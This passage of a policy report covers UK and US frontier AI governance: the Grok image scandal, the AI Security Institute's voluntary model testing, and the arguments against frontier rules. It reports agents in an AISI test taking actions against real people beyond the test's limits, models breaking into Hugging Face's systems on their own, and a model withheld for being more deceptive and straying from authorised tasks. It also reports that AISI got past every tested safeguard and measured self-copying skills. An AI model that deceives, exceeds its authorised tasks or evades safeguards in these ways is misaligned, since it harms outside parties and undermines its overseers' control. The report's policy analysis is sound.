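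Closing the chatbot gap is taking longer. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026), ministers promised on 16 February to move quickly to bring all chatbot providers under the duties on illegal content. They then added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before the Lords. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act by secondary legislation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. They can apply the new rules to services based abroad.

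On 18 March the Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and RPC expected it to oppose the Lords' change in the Commons (*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*).

Ministers began consulting on how to use their new power on 8 December. They propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee, and are asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap (Reuters, *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as AI agents. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport,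 *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

### Did existing law work?

Supporters of the British approach can point out that X restricted Grok ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. Ofcom needed no AI law to start work, and it could compel X to hand over evidence, a power AISI lacks. X also had reason to take the threat of a penalty seriously, because Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines in less than a year of enforcing the Act. The case exposed a gap in the law, and within three months of Ofcom explaining it, Parliament gave ministers the power to fill it.

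This is decent evidence that a regulator with powers can get a company's attention. It is weaker evidence that Ofcom caused the change, because X was also facing criticism from abroad and acted before Ofcom had found anything. Parliament moved quickly partly by luck, since a suitable bill was already under way, and it gave ministers a power to write rules instead of writing them itself. The first duties on standalone chatbots will probably come more than a year after the scandal. Until then, such a chatbot could generate similar images without breaching the Act's duties on illegal content, though its users, and possibly its maker, could face prosecution.

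Critics can reply that all this activity came after people had been harmed. X could stop Grok making new images, but it could not retrieve copies people had already saved. Nobody outside the company had to test the feature before its release. The Act did require X to update its risk assessment before a significant change, and Ofcom is investigating whether it did so properly. But X carried out that assessment itself and needed nobody's approval to proceed. xAI did not have even this duty for illegal images on the standalone service.

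Ordinary users discovered what Grok would do by asking it, and an outside tester could easily have done the same with a photograph of a consenting adult. The result would have protected people only if someone could then have made xAI fix the fault or delay the release. Testing for child abuse images is legally harder, because the test may itself produce illegal material. A UK government policy paper says ministers will be able to let suitable organisations possess generators of such images to test what models can do, but this would not make testing compulsory. The duties now under consultation would also rely mainly on providers assessing their own services.

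It is also too early to say how well the Online Safety Act protects people in general. In November Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee examining it, said Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, a transcript the speakers had not had a chance to correct). The Act may not be fully in operation until mid-2027, according to Woodhouse's Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

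### What carries over to frontier AI

The chatbot gap arose because Parliament defined the regulated services by how they worked in 2023, so a product that worked differently fell outside the law. Two chatbots could pose the same risk while the law covered only one of them. A frontier AI law could go out of date in the same way if it defined what it covers by one technical feature, such as the computing power used in training. Section 248 partly solves this problem by letting ministers change the definitions without a new Act.

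The images spread within weeks, while the investigation has taken most of a year. A slow, fair process is acceptable when its main purpose is to decide on a penalty, but it would be a poor way to stop a model that was already helping someone attack a hospital's computers.

In other respects Grok was an easy case. The images were public, so victims, journalists and Ofcom could see the harm. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, the exchange would be private and the first visible sign might be an outbreak. Sharing the images was already a crime, so Ofcom did not have to decide what counted as unacceptable. Britain has no comparable definition of acceptable risk from a frontier model. X also ran Grok as an online service, so it could change the chatbot for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

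The new power will cover some misuse of frontier models. Priority offences include terrorism and fraud, so ministers could require a chatbot provider to reduce the risk that people use its service to commit them. The power probably does not cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and its operators cannot promptly stop it, unless the system produces illegal content or someone uses it for a priority offence. The power applies only to internet services, so it would probably not cover a dangerous model that a developer was using internally but had not released.

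## The AI Security Institute: testing that companies agree to

AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, so what it learns before a release depends on the terms they agree.

### From taskforce to security institute

AISI began as a taskforce in April 2023, a month after the white paper, when ministers set aside £100 million for a team to study foundation models. In June they put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge. They turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, argued that countries needed to understand the technology better before they could make effective AI policy. The institute would supply evidence and technical tools for regulation, which it would leave to others.

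Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reported that it would work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that it also gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child abuse. Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and some commentators concluded that ministers no longer minded discriminatory AI.

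The institute's work changed less than its name. Its founding document already covered safety and security. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd still listed risks from autonomous systems among AISI's subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The ICO and the equality regulator also already had legal powers over bias, whereas nobody else in government was testing whether a frontier model could help make a weapon.

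The AI minister told Parliament in a written statement that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists by October 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted them despite paying less than the private sector, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

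### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. It placed no duties on companies. A smaller group of governments and leading developers, without China, separately agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. They did not specify how much access a government should get, how early, or what would happen if a company refused.

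In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each company promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training;
- define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable;
- explain how it would keep risks below that level, and not develop or release a model at all if it could not;
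- publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

The last part of the third promise is serious because it could stop a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

The companies promised even less about outside testing. They agreed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including any by their "home governments", which the commitments define as the government of the country where a company is headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the American government. Either company could therefore refuse testing by AISI without clearly breaking the commitments, and AISI has had to rely on its own arrangements with each developer.

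### How a test works

AISI and the developer first agree which version of the model AISI will examine and for how long. An ordinary customer's account is often not enough, because developers add filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks, for instance, and a tester measuring what the model can do needs a version with those filters switched off. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version. Some of AISI's relationships with developers are more formal. It has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, for example, though governments and companies do not normally intend such memoranda to be enforceable in court.

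Specialists then test the model in several areas.

| Area | What AISI tries to find out |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Whether the model can find weaknesses in software and break into simulated networks |
| Biology and chemistry | Whether it gives useful help to somebody trying to make a weapon |
| Safeguards | How much effort it takes to make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse |
| Autonomy | Whether it has abilities that would help it escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers |

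AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from such tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time its experts needed to do so rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of model, so developers could improve their safeguards when they tried. In controlled tests of some of the skills a model would need to copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests did not show that a model would try to copy itself or could do so against a determined defender.

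The developer sees the results and can fix faults before release. AISI says on its website that it also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The public usually hears later and in less detail, partly because a full account of a weakness could help someone exploit it. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. AISI published the evaluation on 19 November, four weeks after customers started using the model.

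If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, AISI can try to persuade the company, warn ministers, and publish what confidentiality and national security allow. Neither AISI nor ministers can require more testing of a frontier model, order changes to it or delay its release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes Narayan telling developers "do not release the system" if they cannot adequately control the risks, but a company could lawfully ignore this.

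### What the cyber tests found in 2026

AISI's best-known results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

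On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that both models did original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before.

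A range is simpler than a real company, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures the models' abilities rather than what a customer could get them to do. The safeguards offer limited reassurance, though, because AISI had found a way round those of every system in its earlier report. The result also covers only one developer, so nobody can yet use the range, Zero Energy, to compare companies' models. AISI expects to test other companies' models on it.

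After the result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reports. This was a good use of a voluntary test, because hospitals and companies could improve their defences whether or not Britain had any power over OpenAI. The result placed no obligation on OpenAI, which had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If AISI had also found the safeguards inadequate, the company would still have decided how to respond.

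Testing also carries risks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and found that AI agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a review of 122 runs across seven models found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. AISI disclosed the incident within about ten days and named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved, which counts against the suspicion that an institute dependent on companies' goodwill will hide findings that embarrass them. The incident also shows that AISI can endanger the public, so anyone designing a law on dangerous AI testing would have to decide who supervises the government's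 tester.

### Late, partial and refused access

Developers were slow to keep the promise they had made at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access. In August 2025 Time magazine reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and given AISI the model only afterwards. Time also reported that 60 MPs and peers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that AISI had tested the model. AISI could have done so after the release, since the commitments do not oblige a company to let it test first.

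The gap in September 2026 was more serious. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for a limited group of approved partners. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not submitted the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Similar organisations in the United States did get access, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain began to fear Washington would become the only place that reviewed frontier AI.

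On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that AISI would not get those models either. The reason emerged two days after the launch. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, so that the US could secure its own systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report.

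British ministers had to negotiate to keep AISI's access. Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked on this with the developers and the American government, including at a gathering of AI companies that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and at the United Nations in New York. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

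Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reversal. A delay that long can take up all the time in which a test could change a product before release.

If Parliament had required access before a model went on sale in Britain, the law would probably have prevented this had Anthropic simply preferred not to share its model. It would have been less effective against pressure from the American government, which had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June, so developers knew that it could do more than ask. A company facing a British duty to share a model and American pressure not to could satisfy both governments by keeping the model out of Britain until the American review ended. British customers would have had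 to wait, and AISI would still not have seen the model.

When a developer refuses, AISI can still test the model after release, like any customer, and it can download open-weight models without permission. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So AISI could still learn what frontier models can do, but several months late. By then anyone else could have downloaded a model with the same abilities, and a warning to defenders would be much less useful.

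### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

Some of the most important findings about frontier AI may come from companies' own tests rather than AISI's. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, describes one example. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

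The companies had told the American government first. Three days before the announcement, America's National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's NCSC learned of the weaknesses from the Americans and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

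The companies had good reasons for this order. They are American, US agencies set many of the cryptographic standards that other countries use, and a secret of this kind is safer when few people know it. Britain also got what it most needed, which was a warning and enough expertise to check it. But the warning reached Britain because the companies chose to report the discovery and the American government chose to pass it on, and British ministers controlled neither decision. Ten weeks earlier, the American government had asked the same two companies to make Britain wait for their models.

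Compulsory testing before release would not have changed much here, because the companies made the discovery with models they had not yet released. Britain would have needed to require companies to report dangerous discoveries made during development. That requirement would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in California, though a company with a British office and customers would have some reason to comply.

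### Why ministers prefer consent

Because testing was voluntary, Britain could start quickly. AISI was testing models within months of its creation, far sooner than Parliament could have passed a law like the Online Safety Act. AISI can also change its tests whenever the models change. It replaced its cyber range with a much harder one in under eight months, whereas a test written into regulations could easily have stayed the same.

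AISI's voluntary pre-release evaluations have also identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In August 2026 Narayan called British access to unreleased frontier models "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same (IT Pro, *Reports: UK could consider regulation*, 2026).

Developers have their own reasons to take part. They get free testing from specialists who can draw on the government's knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, which a private testing firm may lack. They can tell customers that a government institute has examined the product, and they may hope that cooperation makes a law less likely. These reasons are weakest when a company is racing a competitor to release a model and AISI asks for more time, which is when the public would gain most from a delay. Because AISI and the developers keep much of their work confidential,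 outsiders cannot tell how often this conflict has arisen or who gave way.

The argument from trust is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. An inspector with legal powers can demand a copy of a model, but may not know which odd result from training to ask about. Engineers who trust AISI might mention it unprompted. But legal powers do not always destroy cooperation, as the ICO's voluntary audits of recruitment tools showed.

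### Whether AISI should become a regulator

Members of both Houses have asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. In July 2025 the government replied by repeating that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament records. It gave much the same reply in October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions. Neither answer dealt with frontier developers, who have no such regulator. Narayan went further in August 2026, saying the government would consider compulsory testing if regulation seemed likely to help. Reynolds ruled it out in December.

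Supporters of giving AISI powers can point out that it already has the staff. AISI took three years to assemble its specialists, and a new body would have to compete with it for the same few people. AISI also knows the models better than anyone else in government. With powers, it could insist on access to models before release, set a minimum period for testing and require a developer to fix a serious fault.

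They can also argue that a statute would make AISI more independent. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers who are trying to attract AI investment decide its budget and priorities. In December 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This gives AISI influence. Its directors can also write to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But a body so close to ministers would struggle to publish a finding that wrecked one of their investment deals. Statutes give Ofcom and the Information Commission some distance from the government of the day.

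However, AISI could be independent without having powers over companies. Parliament could give it a statutory footing, a protected budget and a right to publish, and still leave testing voluntary.

The best argument against making AISI a regulator is that developers would be less candid with it. A developer that tells AISI about an unexplained behaviour now gets help in understanding it. If AISI could also fine the company or block the model, the company's lawyers would want to check what its engineers said. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by separating the two jobs. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. A separate frontier regulator, which some MPs want, could likewise leave AISI to do research. The separation would only be partial, because the regulator would want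 AISI's findings and developers would know it.

Making AISI a regulator would also take staff away from its scientific work. Enforcement means gathering evidence that will stand up in court, hearing appeals and treating every company alike. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's technical staff could be overstretched even without these duties. They would prefer AISI to help set the standards that private testing firms must meet, and the national accreditation service to certify the firms. That would create more testers and make Britain less dependent on one institute's relationship with a few American companies, but the firms would still need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

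Ministers give most weight to access. Constantin, citing the Guardian, reports that officials fear a new regulator of any kind could end AISI's early access to American models, and Reynolds has made the same argument about a frontier AI law. The fear is reasonable, since a developer that shares models voluntarily can stop. But Britain lost access in September 2026 even though it had no such regulator or law, because another government asked for the access to end. Ministers got it back through diplomacy, which they could also use if AISI had legal powers.

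## The United States: the case for no frontier rules, and how it fared

The Trump administration, which held up AISI's tests in September 2026, had taken office promising to keep out of AI companies' way. In January 2025 Trump revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed, and his officials then tried to stop the states from making their own rules. No other country with leading developers came so close to a hands-off policy. In June 2026, however, Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and ten days later his commerce secretary imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Supporters still defend the original policy, mostly with arguments that do not depend on what the administration did later.

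### What officials can know

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner can collect it. Opponents of frontier AI rules similarly argue that the people who understand a model best work for its developer, and that much of what they know is out of date by the next model. On this view, a detailed rule preserves whatever officials believed when they drafted it. Trump made a simple version of this argument in September 2026, telling reporters that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

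Lawmakers have already had trouble keeping up with AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said AI progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force whose report was less than two years old. In May 2026 European Union negotiators postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready (Jordamøn, *LLMs on Lockdown*, 2026). The negotiators kept the separate rules for the most powerful models.

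But governments can build expertise, as Britain did with AISI. American officials prepared less. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, as saying that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. When it did intervene, Khan said, the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Lawmakers can also write rules that require little knowledge of how models work. California's frontier law mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, so the developers supply the technical knowledge.

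### Permission to innovate

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society can deal with lesser problems as they appear. He argued that if officials must approve a product first, they will tend to block it because of harms they can imagine, while nobody can point to the benefits it would have brought. People also learn to handle a technology by using it. Thierer's main example is the internet. American governments mostly left it alone in the 1990s, and its largest companies developed in the United States.

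The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, applied similar reasoning in May 2026, when the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of models before release. The institute objected that the plan would effectively require official approval and was arguably more intrusive than the oversight Trump had scrapped.

Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are small enough to recover from. Thierer allows for this with his exception for serious harm, so the disagreement is about whether frontier models fall within the exception and who has to prove it. His rule requires critics to prove it. That is reasonable for a website, which anyone can look at, but critics of an unreleased model depend on evidence that its developer can withhold. Requiring developers to report test results would address this without making them seek permission. Approval before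 release would be more burdensome, and a study of 375 model releases has tried to measure the burden of such rules in practice.

### Large companies and small ones

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI regulation would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. He compared its supporters to those of Prohibition, who included both sincere campaigners against alcohol and bootleggers who stood to profit from the ban. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are the heads of large developers, who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors.

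Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it is a larger burden for small companies. If a safety team and its lawyers cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Large developers have also asked for rules. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. This could mean that legislators were sensible, or that companies got the rules they wanted.

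Legislators can reduce the danger by exempting small companies. California's law imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, also based duties on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, an exempt company might still build a dangerous model.

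American experience also suggests that large companies can gain an advantage when there is no law. In August 2026 the White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it, whereas a statute would have been public for any start-up to read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the big developers had read the framework, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that being one of the government's trusted partners may be commercially valuable, since it can help a company win public contracts.

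### Whether China would gain

When the White House began limiting releases in June 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that America was in a global race and could win only by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If American rules slow American companies, Chinese developers will carry on, and the world will get equally dangerous models a little later from companies that Washington cannot influence. Someone familiar with the White House framework told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relied on companies wanting the government's favour, and that "China doesn't care about that."

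Restrictions on access may also lead other countries to use Chinese suppliers. RUSI notes that Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. A government that fears suddenly losing access to an American model has good reason to prefer one it can download and keep.

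However, American companies would not be the only ones with rules to follow. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The size of any Chinese gain would also depend on the rule. Publishing a safety plan takes a developer little time, and it can keep building its next model during a short review. Some rules would even protect the American lead. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to guard their models' parameters against theft, and a rival who stole them would have the model without having to develop it. Sacks's argument is much stronger against rules that keep finished models from customers and allies, as the administration did in June without any new law.

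### Lawsuits instead of rules

Another alternative is to let courts deal with harm after it happens. If developers must pay only for the damage they cause, they have a reason to be careful and can decide which precautions are worth the money. Criminal law covers deliberate misuse. In the order that set up the voluntary review, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

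Companies take the threat of lawsuits seriously. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before selling shares to the public. OpenAI faces a class action over its models breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The claimants argue that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by showing that the models acted autonomously.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, argues that lawsuits work well when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, as frontier developers do, but badly when a company could not pay for all the harm or its victims might never manage to sue. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would want the developer to spend up to that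 much to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and it has reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk justifies.

Victims may also be unable to prove their case, because conversations with a model are usually private. Liability is therefore a reasonable remedy for a chatbot's bad advice or a faulty payment, but a poor one for the rare disasters that frontier laws mainly address. Regulation can also make lawsuits work better by giving courts a published safety plan to compare with the company's conduct. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants both liability and regulation.

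### How far companies restrain themselves

Trump has praised the "tremendous self-policing" of AI developers, and there is evidence for it. In 2026 two companies held back models although no American law required them to. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

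The companies gave something up when they made these decisions, which makes the decisions better evidence than a promise. But OpenAI soon released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can also keep a flawed model from customers and still use it internally.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped. The pause may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's security, but it gives everybody else almost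 no extra time to prepare.

A joint pause would achieve more, but competition law makes one risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok), alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thought safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. The claim may fail, but company lawyers will still be cautious about any joint promise to slow down. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying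 the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

At the White House at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI jointly promised to strengthen their internal controls and accept independent audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball notes that the New York Times reported the same week that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident.

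In early December the White House published deadlines for the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise. But the pledges are still voluntary, the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

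Anthropic itself does not think self-restraint is enough. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in statute.

### Resilience as an alternative

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are sceptical of much of this debate for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They rejected treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent, but did not mean that its effects would be small.

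Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop the position by criticising two others. One is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and remake society. Many heads of AI companies talk like this, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who conclude that slowing the technology down is the main way to stay safe. The other position defends existing professions and institutions against change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations can change will limit its effects.

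Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. Even if AI suggests many more promising drugs, clinical trials will still take years. The first group ignores this delay, and the second treats it as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They also object to people who resist self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

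To reduce risk, they favour using many defences at once, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on keeping dangerous ones away from people who would misuse them or on training every model to behave safely. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that frontier agents had produced. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

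Resilience deals with open-weight models better than licensing does, because defences still work after somebody has copied the model. It is weaker where attackers can move faster than defenders. A hospital may need months to replace old software, while a new model can reach millions of people in a day. Defenders also need somebody to test models before release so that they know what is coming. Trump's June order combined the two, creating a clearinghouse to find and fix software weaknesses and offering rural hospitals and community banks help getting defensive tools. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that resilience makes every frontier rule unnecessary, so their argument only partly supports those who oppose all such rules.

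### Deregulation in Washington, new laws in the states

During 2025 the federal government tried to remove AI rules and to stop states from making their own. Republicans in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Some senators mainly wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on the imitation of musicians, so the vote is stronger evidence of support for states' power to regulate AI than of support for frontier rules.

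The administration kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override them. *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomed the March proposal as a return to a pro-AI position. But a government that opposes AI regulation can still put a lot of pressure on a developer. Only weeks before the proposal, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use.

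The states continued to regulate AI. California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a lighter one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must say whether they used an outside evaluator, but they do not have to use one. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot stop a release.

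New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has since approved a bill that goes further by requiring outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York had included the same requirement in their bills but later removed it, in New York after fierce opposition.

California's law shows that a frontier law need not require licences or official approval. The law's effect is less clear, because the leading companies had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks. It may mainly affect companies that would otherwise break that promise. The law also weakens the objection that frontier rules would drive developers out of Britain, because a British duty modelled on California's would add little to what they already have to do.

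### Claude Mythos and the review order

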